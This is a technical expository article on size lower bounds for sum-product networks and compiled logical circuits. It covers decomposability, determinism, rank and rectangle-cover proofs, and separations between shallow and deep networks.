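# Size lower bounds for sum-product networks and compiled circuits

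## What the circuits are and why their size matters

A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that computes a probability distribution over many variables. A program can use it to answer questions about the distribution exactly, in time proportional to the size of the circuit. For example, given a circuit for a distribution over diseases and test results, a program can compute the probability of a disease from the three tests a patient has had, averaging over the forty tests nobody ran. Most other probabilistic models give only an approximate answer to such a question, or take exponential time to give an exact one. But the circuit itself may have to be enormous. A size lower bound is a theorem that every circuit of some kind for a particular function has at least a certain number of nodes.

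The idea has had several names. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes arithmetic circuits as probably the earliest version. The name "sum-product network" comes from *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2012), which first appeared in 2011. Researchers at UCLA later proposed "probabilistic circuit" as an umbrella term for these models and their close relatives.

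### Sums, products and leaves

A circuit is a directed acyclic graph: nodes joined by one-way edges, with no loops. At the bottom sit the leaves, each a function of a single variable. A sum node multiplies each of its children by a weight and adds the results, a product node multiplies its children together, and the value at the top node (the root) is the output. For binary variables two leaves per variable are enough. The leaf x₁ has the value 1 when X₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise, and the leaf ¬x₁ does the reverse. Poon and Domingos give this circuit on two variables as an illustration:

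0.5 (0.6x₁ + 0.4¬x₁)(0.3x₂ + 0.7¬x₂) + 0.2 (0.6x₁ + 0.4¬x₁)(0.2x₂ + 0.8¬x₂) + 0.3 (0.9x₁ + 0.1¬x₁)(0.2x₂ + 0.8¬x₂)

It is a mixture of three simple distributions, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. For the state X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, the three terms are 0.21, 0.096 and 0.216, which add up to a probability of 0.522.

The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on, which is {X₁} for the first bracket and {X₁, X₂} for the root. The size of the circuit is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf. Two of the brackets occur twice in the formula but appear only once each in the graph, because several products can point to the same node. Most of the compactness of large circuits comes from this sharing. The graph here has four leaves, four small sums, three products and the root, so its size is 12 and its depth is 3. Some papers define size as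 the number of edges instead, which is 17 here. The choice rarely matters, since a graph never has more edges than the square of its number of nodes.

### A marginal in one upward pass

Suppose X₂ is unknown and we want the marginal probability that X₁ = 1. The direct method adds the probabilities of the two states where X₁ = 1, which are 0.168 for (1,1) and 0.522 for (1,0), to get 0.69. With twenty unknown binary variables instead of one, this method adds more than a million terms.

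To sum out the unknown variable X₂ in one pass, we set x₁ to 1 and ¬x₁ to 0 as usual, set both leaves of X₂ to 1, and evaluate every node once from the bottom up. Both brackets over X₂ become 1. The three products become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and the root becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. If all leaves are 1, the same pass gives the total over all states, which is the normalising constant of an unnormalised distribution.

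Two properties permit this. A circuit is decomposable if the children of every product node have disjoint scopes, and smooth (or complete) if the children of every sum node have the same scope.

The product of (0.6x₁ + 0.4¬x₁) with itself is not decomposable, because both factors depend on X₁. Its values over the two states sum to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, but the pass with all leaves set to 1 returns 1. The extra 0.48 comes from the cross terms in x₁ · ¬x₁, which are zero in every real state but not when both leaves are 1. The sum 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is not smooth, because its children depend on different variables. Its values over the four states sum to 2, but the pass returns 1. It counts the first term once instead of once for each value of X₂, and does the same with the second term and X₁. Replacing x₁ with x₁(x₂ + ¬x₂) and x₂ with x₂(x₁ + ¬x₁) makes the sum smooth, and the pass then returns 2.

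Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, prove that any circuit of size s has a smooth equivalent of size O(s²), and that the conversion preserves decomposability. Decomposability is therefore the restriction that can increase size substantially. Poon and Domingos originally required only consistency, a weaker condition that lets a variable recur under a product as long as it does not occur as x in one child and as ¬x in another. Allowing this saves only a modest amount of size, because Peharz, Tschiatschek and colleagues, in *On Theoretical Properties of Sum-Product Networks* (2015), show how to convert any smooth and consistent network into a decomposable one with at most quadratically more nodes.

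Martens and Medabalimi show that a circuit must be smooth and decomposable for the one-pass marginal to work with every choice of leaf functions, setting aside zero weights and variables that have only one possible value. Some unusual circuits lack these properties but still allow the pass with one particular choice of leaf functions.

### The most probable state

Another common task is to find the single most probable state. The obvious recipe is to replace every sum by a maximum, run the upward pass, and then walk back down along the winning children. On a smooth and decomposable circuit this can go wrong. Take the mixture

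0.4 x₁x₂ + 0.3 ¬x₁(0.1x₂ + 0.9¬x₂) + 0.3 (0.1x₁ + 0.9¬x₁)¬x₂.

The state (0,0) is the most probable, with 0.27 from each of the last two terms, or 0.54 in total. The maximum pass compares the individual terms, 0.4, 0.27 and 0.27, and so returns (1,1) instead. Poon and Domingos claim that the pass works for decomposable networks, but they include hidden variables in the state, one for the choice of child at each sum node. The highest value for a state combined with such a choice is 0.4.

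Finding the most probable state of the observed variables requires the circuit to be deterministic as well, meaning that for every input, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. The sum at each node then equals its largest term. The circuit 0.7 x₁(0.2x₂ + 0.8¬x₂) + 0.3 ¬x₁(0.6x₂ + 0.4¬x₂) is deterministic, since the value of X₁ makes one of the two outer terms zero and the value of X₂ does the same inside each bracket. The maximum pass therefore correctly returns (1,0), with probability 0.56. Finding the most probable state is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and few expect one. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) and the survey *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) both list determinism as the extra condition that makes the task tractable.

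### A fixed way of splitting, and a ban on subtraction

Decomposability allows different products to split the same variables differently. For example, a decomposable circuit on four variables may add f(X₁,X₂) · g(X₃,X₄) to h(X₁,X₃) · k(X₂,X₄). In a structured-decomposable circuit, every product must split its variables according to a single binary tree, called a vtree, whose leaves are the variables. If the vtree separates {X₁,X₂} from {X₃,X₄} at the root, the second product is not allowed.

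Two circuits with the same vtree can be multiplied efficiently, which *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) describes as a core subroutine for many applications. This works because the product of f(X₁,X₂) · g(X₃,X₄) and f′(X₁,X₂) · g′(X₃,X₄) equals ff′ · gg′, whose two factors again have disjoint scopes, so the procedure can continue down the tree. With h and k in the second circuit, the factors cannot be regrouped this way. According to *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), learning algorithms and programs that translate other models into circuits often impose this vtree structure.

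The last property is monotonicity. A circuit is monotone if all its weights and constants are non-negative, so it never subtracts. Sum-product networks are monotone by definition. A circuit can use negative numbers and still compute a non-negative function. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. The monotone circuit x₁¬x₂ + ¬x₁x₂ computes the same function, and with only two variables, the choice between the circuits makes no important difference to size.

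### The same circuits in logic

Replacing the sums in a sum-product network with ORs and the products with ANDs, and dropping the weights, gives a circuit that computes a true-or-false function. If negation occurs only at the inputs and the AND nodes are decomposable, the circuit is a DNNF (decomposable negation normal form). If it is also deterministic, meaning that at most one child of each OR node is true for any input, it is a d-DNNF.

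The condition "X₁ or X₂" shows why the "d" in d-DNNF matters for counting. Written as x₁ ∨ x₂, it is a DNNF but not a d-DNNF, because the state (1,1) makes both children of the OR true. Written as x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂), it is a d-DNNF. We can count the satisfying states by making the circuit smooth, replacing OR with addition and AND with multiplication, and setting all leaves to 1. This gives the correct count, 2 + 1 = 3, for the d-DNNF, but 2 + 2 = 4 for the plain DNNF because (1,1) is counted twice.

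Two stricter classes come up often. An OBDD (ordered binary decision diagram) tests one variable at a time, in the same order on every path. For example, it might test X₁ and then test X₂ only if X₁ is 0. An SDD (sentential decision diagram) follows a vtree, and at each step it branches on a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive conditions over a group of variables. OBDDs are essentially SDDs whose vtree splits off a single variable each time, and SDDs are a special kind of d-DNNF.

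Knowledge compilation means translating a logical formula or a probabilistic model into one of these forms once, perhaps with a lot of computation, so that many later queries can be answered quickly. For years, arithmetic circuits were also used mainly for this. Poon and Domingos argued for learning them from data as models in their own right.

The correspondence between arithmetic and logical circuits is exact enough to transfer theorems from one to the other. De Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, relabel the nodes of a monotone arithmetic circuit as just described, with every non-zero constant becoming "true". The graph stays the same and the restrictions still hold. The states that satisfy the logical circuit are exactly those to which the original circuit gives a non-zero value, called its support.

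### What a class can represent, and at what size

None of these restrictions excludes any distribution on finitely many binary variables. De Colnet and Mengel show this by writing one term for each state in the support, such as 0.3 · x₁¬x₂x₃ for the state (1,0,1) with probability 0.3, and adding the terms. The result is smooth, decomposable, deterministic and monotone, and its products can follow any vtree. But it is effectively a lookup table, with up to 2ⁿ terms for n variables, so universality is almost no reason to choose these circuits. As Peharz puts it, the representation size "might just be infeasible".

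Circuit classes are compared by succinctness, also called expressive efficiency. A class A of circuits is at least as succinct as a class B if there is one fixed polynomial p such that every circuit C in B has an equivalent circuit C′ in A with |C′| ≤ p(|C|), where the bars denote size. (The inequality in de Colnet and Mengel's Definition 5 appears to swap the two sizes; their results fit the version given here.) A class with fewer restrictions is at least as succinct as a stricter one because it contains all the stricter one's circuits. To show that a restriction such as determinism can make circuits much larger, one needs a family of functions, one for each n, that have small circuits without determinism, and a proof that every deterministic circuit for them is large. Such a result is called a separation. The family must be infinite because, for any single function, some polynomial satisfies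 the inequality.

### Even parity, three ways

Two representations of the same distribution can differ greatly in size. Poon and Domingos illustrate the advantage of a sum-product network over a mixture with the uniform distribution on bit strings with an even number of 1s.

As a table, the distribution needs 2ⁿ entries. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576, half of them zero.

A flat mixture is a weighted sum of terms, each of which treats the variables as independent. To represent the uniform distribution over n-bit strings with an even number of 1s, it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or 524,288 for n = 20. Suppose one term gives positive probability to both values of some variable. Take a string to which the term gives positive probability and flip that variable. Because the variables are independent within the term, the new string also has positive probability. But one of the two strings has an odd number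 of 1s, so its probability should be zero. Each term must therefore put all its weight on a single string, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ even strings to cover.

As a circuit, it needs only a running record of the parity so far. Let Eᵢ be a node that is non-zero when the first i bits contain an even number of 1s, and Oᵢ the same for odd. Start with E₁ = ¬x₁ and O₁ = x₁, and continue with

Eᵢ = ½ Eᵢ₋₁¬xᵢ + ½ Oᵢ₋₁xᵢ and Oᵢ = ½ Oᵢ₋₁¬xᵢ + ½ Eᵢ₋₁xᵢ.

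The root is Eₙ. Each step adds two sums, four products and two leaves, and the last step can leave out Oₙ, so the circuit has 8n − 9 nodes. For n = 20 that is 151 nodes, and the output on every even string is exactly 1/524,288. The circuit is small because Eᵢ and Oᵢ both reuse Eᵢ₋₁ and Oᵢ₋₁. It is also smooth, decomposable, deterministic, structured and monotone, so for parity these restrictions barely increase the size.

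Martens and Medabalimi generalise the trick to any function that a machine can compute by reading its n inputs once in a fixed order. If the machine has k possible memory states, the function has a smooth and decomposable circuit of size on the order of nk². Parity needs two memory states. Deciding whether most of the bits are 1 requires counting them, which takes about n states and gives a circuit of size on the order of n³.

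Linear growth (8n − 9) and cubic growth are both polynomial, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds them. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Functions such as n^(log₂ n), whose exponent grows slowly with n, lie between the two. Both these functions and exponential ones are super-polynomial.

| n | 8n − 9 | n³ | n^(log₂ n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 151 | 8,000 | about 420,000 | about 1 million |
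| 40 | 311 | 64,000 | about 340 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 791 | 1 million | about 19 trillion | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Growth rates describe what happens as n increases, but constants can greatly change the bound at any particular n. A lower bound of 2^(n/1000) is exponential, yet for a thousand variables it guarantees only two nodes.

### The speculation of 2011

If a distribution has a small circuit, its marginals are easy to compute. So a distribution whose marginals are hard to compute has no small circuit, at least under standard assumptions of complexity theory, and this isn't a flaw in circuits. The interesting question is whether every distribution with easy marginals has a small circuit.

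According to Martens and Medabalimi, Poon and Domingos observed in 2011 that essentially every known model with tractable marginals was a sum-product network, and speculated that compact networks might exist for all distributions with tractable marginals. *Sum-Product-Quotient Networks* (2017) gives the same account. There was some reason to think this. Poon and Domingos could rewrite the familiar tractable models as networks without losing compactness, including mixture models and thin junction trees (graphical models whose graph is close to a tree). Networks could also represent parity compactly, which neither of those models could. In the 2011 paper itself, Poon and Domingos were more cautious about practical use. They acknowledged that many distributions have no network of polynomial size, and treated whether the rest suffice for real problems as an empirical question.

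Martens and Medabalimi found a distribution whose marginals are easy to compute but for which every smooth and decomposable sum-product network is exponentially large. This disproves the speculation that requiring decomposability rules out small networks only for distributions whose marginals are hard to compute anyway.

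## How a size lower bound is proved

Almost every distribution lacks a small circuit, and a short counting argument proves it. Naming one such distribution is much harder.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and a support may include or omit each of them, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible supports. In a logical circuit with s nodes, where every AND and OR has two children, each node is one of the 2n literals (a variable or its negation), one of the two constants, or an AND or OR of two other nodes. Each node therefore has at most 2s² + 2n + 2 options, and there are at most (2s² + 2n + 2)^s circuits. For n = 20 and s = 30,000, this is about 2^922,000 circuits for 2^1,048,576 supports, so fewer than one support in 2^126,000 has a circuit of 30,000 nodes or fewer. For general n, almost every support needs at least about 2ⁿ/(2n) nodes. The same bound applies to a monotone probabilistic circuit with such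 a support, because relabelling its nodes would give a logical circuit of the same size for that support.

This count doesn't work for distributions that are positive everywhere, since they all have the same support. For these we can instead count free parameters, of which each distribution has 2ⁿ − 1. If a circuit has fewer weights than that, the distributions it can represent across all settings of its weights form a set with zero volume.

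Neither count uses decomposability or determinism. Almost every support is hard for unrestricted AND/OR circuits too, so we can't use a typical support to measure how much a particular restriction increases circuit size. A typical support is also of little practical interest, because specifying it takes about 2ⁿ bits. A separation needs a function with a short description, such as a formula or a small circuit from a less restricted class. Counting can't show that a particular function is hard, so once we have picked one, we have to prove that no small circuit of the restricted kind computes it.

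### From a circuit to a short sum

Most lower bounds for decomposable circuits rest on a theorem that converts a small circuit into a short sum. Martens and Medabalimi prove it in the following form. If a smooth and decomposable monotone circuit of size s computes a function f of n variables, then

f = g₁(Y₁)h₁(Z₁) + g₂(Y₂)h₂(Z₂) + … + gₖ(Yₖ)hₖ(Zₖ), with k ≤ s².

All the factors are non-negative, and each pair (Yᵢ, Zᵢ) is a balanced partition of the n variables, meaning that each part holds between one third and two thirds of them. Showing that every such sum for f is long therefore proves that f has no small circuit. De Colnet and Mengel cite a 1980 paper by Valiant as an early use of this approach, and note that several authors have independently proved variants of the theorem.

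Without the balance condition, the theorem would give no useful lower bound. If one part could hold a single variable, two terms would always be enough, because any function f equals x₁ · f(1, X₂, …, Xₙ) + ¬x₁ · f(0, X₂, …, Xₙ).

The proof decomposes the circuit one node at a time. It first replaces every product of more than two factors with a tree of two-factor products. A walk then starts at the root and always moves to the child with the largest scope. The scope stays the same at a sum node, because the circuit is smooth, and keeps at least half its variables at a product node, because the two children divide the scope between them. A single step therefore never takes the scope from above 2n/3 variables to below n/3. Since the walk ends at a leaf, which has only one variable, it must pass through a node v whose scope Y is balanced, meaning that Y contains between n/3 and 2n/3 variables.

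Next, to split off everything that passes through v, we replace v with a new variable t and expand the circuit as a polynomial. Because the circuit is decomposable, no product multiplies v by itself or by anything else that depends on Y. The polynomial therefore has the form t · h + r, where neither h nor r contains t and h depends only on the remaining variables Z. If v computes the function g, the first term of the sum is g(Y)h(Z).

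Finally, we delete v by setting it to zero, which leaves a smooth and decomposable circuit for r with at least one fewer node. We repeat the procedure on this circuit until nothing is left. Each round produces one term and removes at least one node, so there are at most as many terms as nodes.

In the even-parity circuit from the previous section with n = 4, a balanced scope has exactly two variables. The walk goes from E₄ through E₃ to E₂, which is non-zero when X₁ = X₂. E₂ contributes to the root through E₃ when X₃ = X₄ = 0 and through O₃ when X₃ = X₄ = 1, so the first term is E₂ · ¼(¬x₃¬x₄ + x₃x₄). After we delete E₂, the walk reaches O₂, and the second term is O₂ · ¼(x₃¬x₄ + ¬x₃x₄). Nothing remains after we delete O₂. The circuit has 23 nodes but the sum has only two terms, because deleting a shared node removes all its uses at once.

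The square in s² comes entirely from the first step, which can turn one product with many factors into many products. De Colnet and Mengel use circuits whose nodes all have two children, so they need only s terms. If f needs K terms, a circuit with two children per node has at least K nodes, but a general circuit may have as few as √K, so an exponential bound has half the exponent. The gap mostly disappears if size means the number of edges, since the trees add fewer nodes than the original graph has edges.

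A short sum doesn't imply a small circuit, because the factors gᵢ and hᵢ may be any functions, including ones without small circuits. The theorem also can't give a bound above 2^(n/3), even though counting shows that most supports need far larger circuits. This is because every f can be written as a sum with one term for each of the 2^(n/3) assignments to a part Y that contains a third of the variables.

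### Covering a support with rectangles

For logical circuits, the counterpart of a term is a rectangle, a Boolean function that is the AND of two functions on disjoint sets of variables. An example is (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬x₄). If we tabulate its values, with a row for each assignment to X₁ and X₂ and a column for each assignment to X₃ and X₄, we can reorder the rows and columns so that the 1s form a solid rectangle.

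Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* that the set of satisfying states of every DNNF of size s is the union of at most s balanced rectangles.

Their proof uses certificates, which show that a state satisfies the circuit. We build a certificate by starting at the root and keeping one true child of each OR we reach and both children of each AND. By decomposability, these nodes form a tree. Suppose that two states a and b both have certificates that pass through a node v. We can replace the part of b's certificate below v with the corresponding part of a's. The result certifies the state that agrees with a on the variables below v and with b on all the others. A set of states that allows every such exchange is a rectangle, so the states with certificates through v form a rectangle. The rest of the proof repeats the earlier walking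 and deleting.

In a d-DNNF every satisfying state has exactly one certificate, so deleting v removes exactly the states in its rectangle, and the rectangles in the cover never overlap. The rectangles may overlap in a plain DNNF. Bova and colleagues give the example of a circuit D ∨ D made of two copies of the same subcircuit, where deleting the top node of one copy removes no states.

Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved in 2010 that, for a structured circuit of size s, any node of the vtree gives a cover with at most s rectangles, all of which separate the variables below that node from the rest. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) sharpens the bound by replacing s with the circuit's width, the largest number of OR nodes that belong to any one node of the vtree.

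| Circuit | May the rectangles overlap? | May they use different partitions? |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | yes | yes |
| d-DNNF | no | yes |
| Structured DNNF | yes | no |
| Structured d-DNNF | no | no |

A single satisfying state is a rectangle under any partition, so every function has covers of all four kinds. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (2020) uses this observation for balanced disjoint covers. The only question is therefore how many rectangles a function needs.

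Researchers had studied that question for decades in communication complexity, the theory of how many bits two people must exchange to compute a function when each knows only part of the input. According to *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016), covers with varying partitions were first used to prove lower bounds for branching programs, flowcharts that test one variable at a time, in no fixed order.

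Bova and colleagues could therefore take their lower bounds from existing theorems. One, by Jukna and Schnitger, concerns a function whose input is a graph on n vertices, with one bit for each possible edge. The function is 1 if the graph contains none of the triangles on a certain list of O(n²) triangles. A formula of size O(n²) expresses this condition, but every balanced cover of the function has 2^Ω(n²) rectangles, so every DNNF for it has at least that many nodes. Because the function has only n(n − 1)/2 variables, this is the largest bound the method can give, up to a constant in the exponent. The theorem shows that a suitable list of triangles exists but doesn't construct one. This is enough for a separation, because every such list has a short formula.

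Later authors have adapted the cover theorem. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (2023) contains a version in which the partitions are balanced on any chosen subset of the variables, which is useful when only those variables make the function hard. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) derives a DNNF lower bound from a two-player game that builds the cover one rectangle per round.

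### The rank of the value matrix

We still need a way to show that a function requires many terms. If all the terms use the same partition, linear algebra provides one. Let EQUAL be the function of n bits that is 1 when the first half of the input equals the second half, and 0 otherwise. For n = 4 and the partition into {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, its value matrix is:

| X₁X₂ \ X₃X₄ | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
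|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The value matrix of EQUAL has rank 4. The value matrix of a single term g(Y)h(Z) has rank at most 1, because each row is a multiple of the list of values of h. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. So a sum of terms g(X₁,X₂)h(X₃,X₄) that equals EQUAL must have at least four terms.

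For general n, the value matrix is the identity matrix with 2^(n/2) rows. Martens and Medabalimi use its rank, 2^(n/2), as a lower bound on the number of terms, which is 1,048,576 when n = 40. A structured circuit with two children per node needs at least as many nodes if its vtree separates the two halves of the input. The argument doesn't depend on the signs of the numbers, so it also applies to circuits that subtract.

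A different partition changes the conclusion completely. If X₁ and X₃ are in one part and X₂ and X₄ are in the other, EQUAL is a single term, the product of (x₁x₃ + ¬x₁¬x₃) and (x₂x₄ + ¬x₂¬x₄). For general n, a product of n/2 such factors, one for each pair of bits that must agree, is a smooth and decomposable circuit with 3.5n + 1 nodes, or 141 nodes for n = 40.

EQUAL is thus hard only for circuits that must split the variables badly. To prove a size lower bound for all structured circuits computing a function, we need high rank under every balanced partition, because a circuit may follow any vtree. For overlapping covers, *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) uses an equivalent approach, taking the minimum of a communication measure over all balanced partitions. De Colnet and Mengel use expander graphs, which are sparse but very well connected, to build functions with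 high rank under every balanced partition.

If the terms of a sum may use different partitions, rank no longer gives a lower bound on the number of terms. For example, the single term for EQUAL has rank 1 under its own partition but rank 2^(n/2) under the partition into halves. The bound still holds for circuits so shallow that each term is a product of single-variable functions, because such a term has rank 1 under every partition.

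In the logical setting, rank also requires the rectangles to be disjoint. The matrices of disjoint rectangles add up to the value matrix of the function, but where two rectangles overlap, the sum is 2 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues use the function

(x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ),

with the x variables in one part and the y variables in the other. Each bracket is a rectangle, so n overlapping rectangles cover the function. But its rank is at least 2ⁿ − 1. The negation of the function has a value matrix of full rank 2ⁿ, a standard fact that *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* (2017) also relies on, and negating a function changes its rank by at most 1. For n = 2, two overlapping rectangles suffice, but any disjoint cover under this partition needs at least three. A d-DNNF whose vtree keeps the x variables together therefore needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 nodes,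 while a plain DNNF with the same vtree needs a number proportional to n.

### How much of the support one term can cover

The coverage method is another way to bound the number of terms, and it allows terms to overlap and to use different partitions. If f is a sum of non-negative terms, every term is zero wherever f is zero, so the support of each term is a rectangle inside the support of f. If no balanced rectangle inside the support contains more than a fraction δ of it, the sum needs at least 1/δ terms to cover it.

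Martens and Medabalimi compare the two factors of a term to two voters who each see roughly half of the input. The term is non-zero only if both vote yes. They must never both approve a state outside the support, and neither knows what the other sees, so they have to reject most states in the support as well.

For even parity, suppose a rectangle contains only strings with an even number of 1s. Its assignments to Y must all have the same parity, since otherwise we could combine an odd assignment to Y with an even assignment to Z and get a string with an odd number of 1s. The rectangle therefore contains at most half of the support, so any decomposition needs at least two terms. The decomposition of the parity circuit above has exactly two.

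For EQUAL under the partition into halves, suppose that a rectangle contains both (a, a) and (b, b), with a ≠ b. It must then contain (a, b) as well, which is outside the support. Each rectangle thus covers only one of the 2^(n/2) states in the support. This gives the same bound as rank, but it now holds for overlapping rectangles too. A set of states of which no two fit into one rectangle is a fooling set. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) uses a fooling-set bound for the function

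(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ),

again with the x variables separated from the y variables. One fooling set consists of the 2ⁿ states in which every yᵢ is the opposite of xᵢ. If we exchange the y parts of two such states, at least one of the results has some xᵢ and yᵢ both equal to 0. The function therefore needs 2ⁿ rectangles even with overlaps, while the version with ANDs and ORs interchanged needs only n.

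A fooling set applies to one partition at a time. To bound all decomposable monotone circuits, we need a δ that is small for every balanced partition, and proving this is usually the hard part. Martens and Medabalimi prove it for the spanning trees of a graph, where any one term can cover only an exponentially small share of the trees.

Coverage bounds can't show that a function with a small DNNF has no small d-DNNF. If k rectangles that may overlap cover a support, at least one of them contains at least 1/k of it, so a coverage bound never exceeds the size of the smallest such cover. A small DNNF guarantees that this cover is small. Rank bounds don't help either, because rectangles from a d-DNNF may use different partitions. Bova and colleagues instead rely on a theorem by Sauerhoff about disjoint covers of one particular function. That theorem needs a more specialised proof.

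### From supports to probabilities

Many of the known separations concern logical circuits, and de Colnet and Mengel's support map extends them to monotone probabilistic circuits. The map, described in the previous section, relabels sums as ORs and products as ANDs. It preserves the support because non-negative numbers can't cancel. A sum with positive weights is non-zero exactly when at least one child is non-zero, and a product is non-zero exactly when all its children are.

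Suppose a Boolean function f has a small DNNF but no small d-DNNF. Reversing the relabelling on the DNNF, with all weights equal to 1, gives a small, decomposable, monotone circuit P whose support is the set of satisfying states of f. Any decomposable, deterministic, monotone circuit Q that computes the same function as P must be large, because the support map turns Q into a d-DNNF for f of the same size.

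P doesn't have to compute f. For example, x₁ ∨ x₂ becomes x₁ + x₂, which is 2 when both variables are 1. The argument about Q still holds because it uses only the support, so the lower bound applies to every distribution with that support.

De Colnet and Mengel state the transfer as an equivalence: one class of monotone circuits is at least as succinct as another if and only if the same holds for the corresponding logical classes. Lower bounds need only the direction just described. The other direction is false for arbitrary classes. For example, monotone circuits whose constants are all 0 or 1 have the same logical counterparts as monotone circuits in general, but they can't output ½. This doesn't affect De Colnet and Mengel's comparisons, because for the classes they compare, either one contains the other or there is an explicit conversion between them.

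More seriously, the bound can vanish after a tiny change in the probabilities. Mixing any distribution with a very small share of the uniform distribution makes every state possible, so the corresponding logical function is always true and has a trivial circuit. Covering the support also gives only a trivial bound, since one rectangle covers everything. Rank is more robust. Adding the same small positive number to every entry of EQUAL's value matrix leaves its rank at 2^(n/2). Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, avoid the problem for deterministic circuits by removing states of very low probability before taking the support.

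### When weights may be negative

The decomposition theorem doesn't depend on signs, so a smooth and decomposable circuit that subtracts still gives a short sum of products over balanced partitions. But the terms may now be negative and can cancel, so the support map no longer works. For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the map gives a logical circuit that is true at (1,1), although the polynomial is 0 there.

The coverage method also fails when terms can cancel, because a term can then be nonzero where f is zero. Let a and b be two m-bit numbers and let f = (a − b)², with the bits of a in one part and the bits of b in the other. If subtraction is allowed, three terms are enough, since f = a² − 2ab + b². If all terms must be non-negative, we need at least m. Each number a has a list of the terms whose first factor is positive at a. If two different numbers a and b had the same list, the term that is positive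 at (a, b) would also be positive at (b, b), where f is zero. All 2^m numbers therefore have different lists, which requires at least m terms.

Rank still works for structured circuits that subtract, and can give exponential lower bounds for them. Neither rank nor coverage applies to circuits that may both subtract and split the variables differently at different products. The best lower bound de Colnet and Mengel could cite for such circuits in 2021 was nearly quadratic.

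## Shallow against deep circuits, and trees against shared subcircuits

A flat mixture, like the one with 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for even parity, is a smooth and decomposable circuit with only three layers: the leaves, the products and a single sum. The small parity circuit has many more layers, and its nodes share children. If we limit the number of layers or forbid sharing, some functions need much larger circuits, even though neither limit makes marginals easier to compute.

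### Three layers against four

Multiplying out the brackets turns any sum-product network into an equivalent one with three layers. Poon and Domingos trained networks with more than 30 hidden layers (layers between the leaves and the root), but nobody had yet proved that this depth gave any advantage. In 2011, Delalleau and Bengio proved in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* that multiplying out can make a network much larger.

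The main example is a family of networks with n = 4, 16, 64, … inputs. For four inputs, the function is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. For 16 inputs, it is AB + CD, where A, B, C and D are copies of the four-input function on separate variables. Each further step combines four copies in the same way. The network has n − 1 nodes above the leaves and a depth of log₂ n. If each copy has k monomials (products of variables) when multiplied out, then AB + CD has 2k². The number of monomials is therefore 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 for the first four sizes, and 2^(√n − 1) in general.

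These monomials fall into two groups with no variables in common, so the function doesn't factor and the root of a three-layer network must be a sum. No monomial consists of a single variable, so every hidden node must be a product. Each product computes one monomial, so the hidden layer needs at least 2^(√n − 1) nodes.

The proof compares the coefficients of polynomials with real-valued inputs. As Delalleau and Bengio pointed out, it doesn't extend directly to binary inputs, where different polynomials such as x and x² can have the same values.

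Martens and Medabalimi gave a shorter proof of a stronger result, for binary inputs and arbitrary leaf functions. In a smooth and decomposable three-layer network, each node in the second layer either adds functions of the same variable or multiplies functions of different variables. Both kinds of node compute a product of single-variable functions, and the network outputs either one such product or a weighted sum of them. The rank bound from the previous section therefore applies under every partition, so the second layer of a network for EQUAL needs at least 2^(n/2) nodes.

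For n = 40, that is 1,048,576 nodes. That many are also enough, since the circuit can use one product for each string whose halves agree. The 141-node circuit for EQUAL from the previous section has only one more layer.

| n | Delalleau and Bengio's function: deep network | Same function: three layers | EQUAL: four layers | EQUAL: three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 8 | 25 | 256 |
| 64 | 63 | 128 | 97 | about 4.3 billion |
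| 256 | 255 | 32,768 | 385 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | about 2.1 billion | 1,537 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

The table counts all nodes above the leaves for the deeper networks, but only the second-layer nodes for the three-layer networks. At n = 16, the shallow network for Delalleau and Bengio's function is smaller than the deep one.

The rank theorem also extends their bound to binary inputs. If we split every bottom pair, such as x₁ and x₂, between the two parts, the value matrix of their function has rank 2^(√n − 1).

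EQUAL stays hard for three-layer networks even if they can subtract, but parity becomes easy, since ½ + ½(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2xₙ) computes even parity with two terms. Delalleau and Bengio left open whether allowing small errors could keep a three-layer network small, and Martens and Medabalimi showed that it can't for EQUAL.

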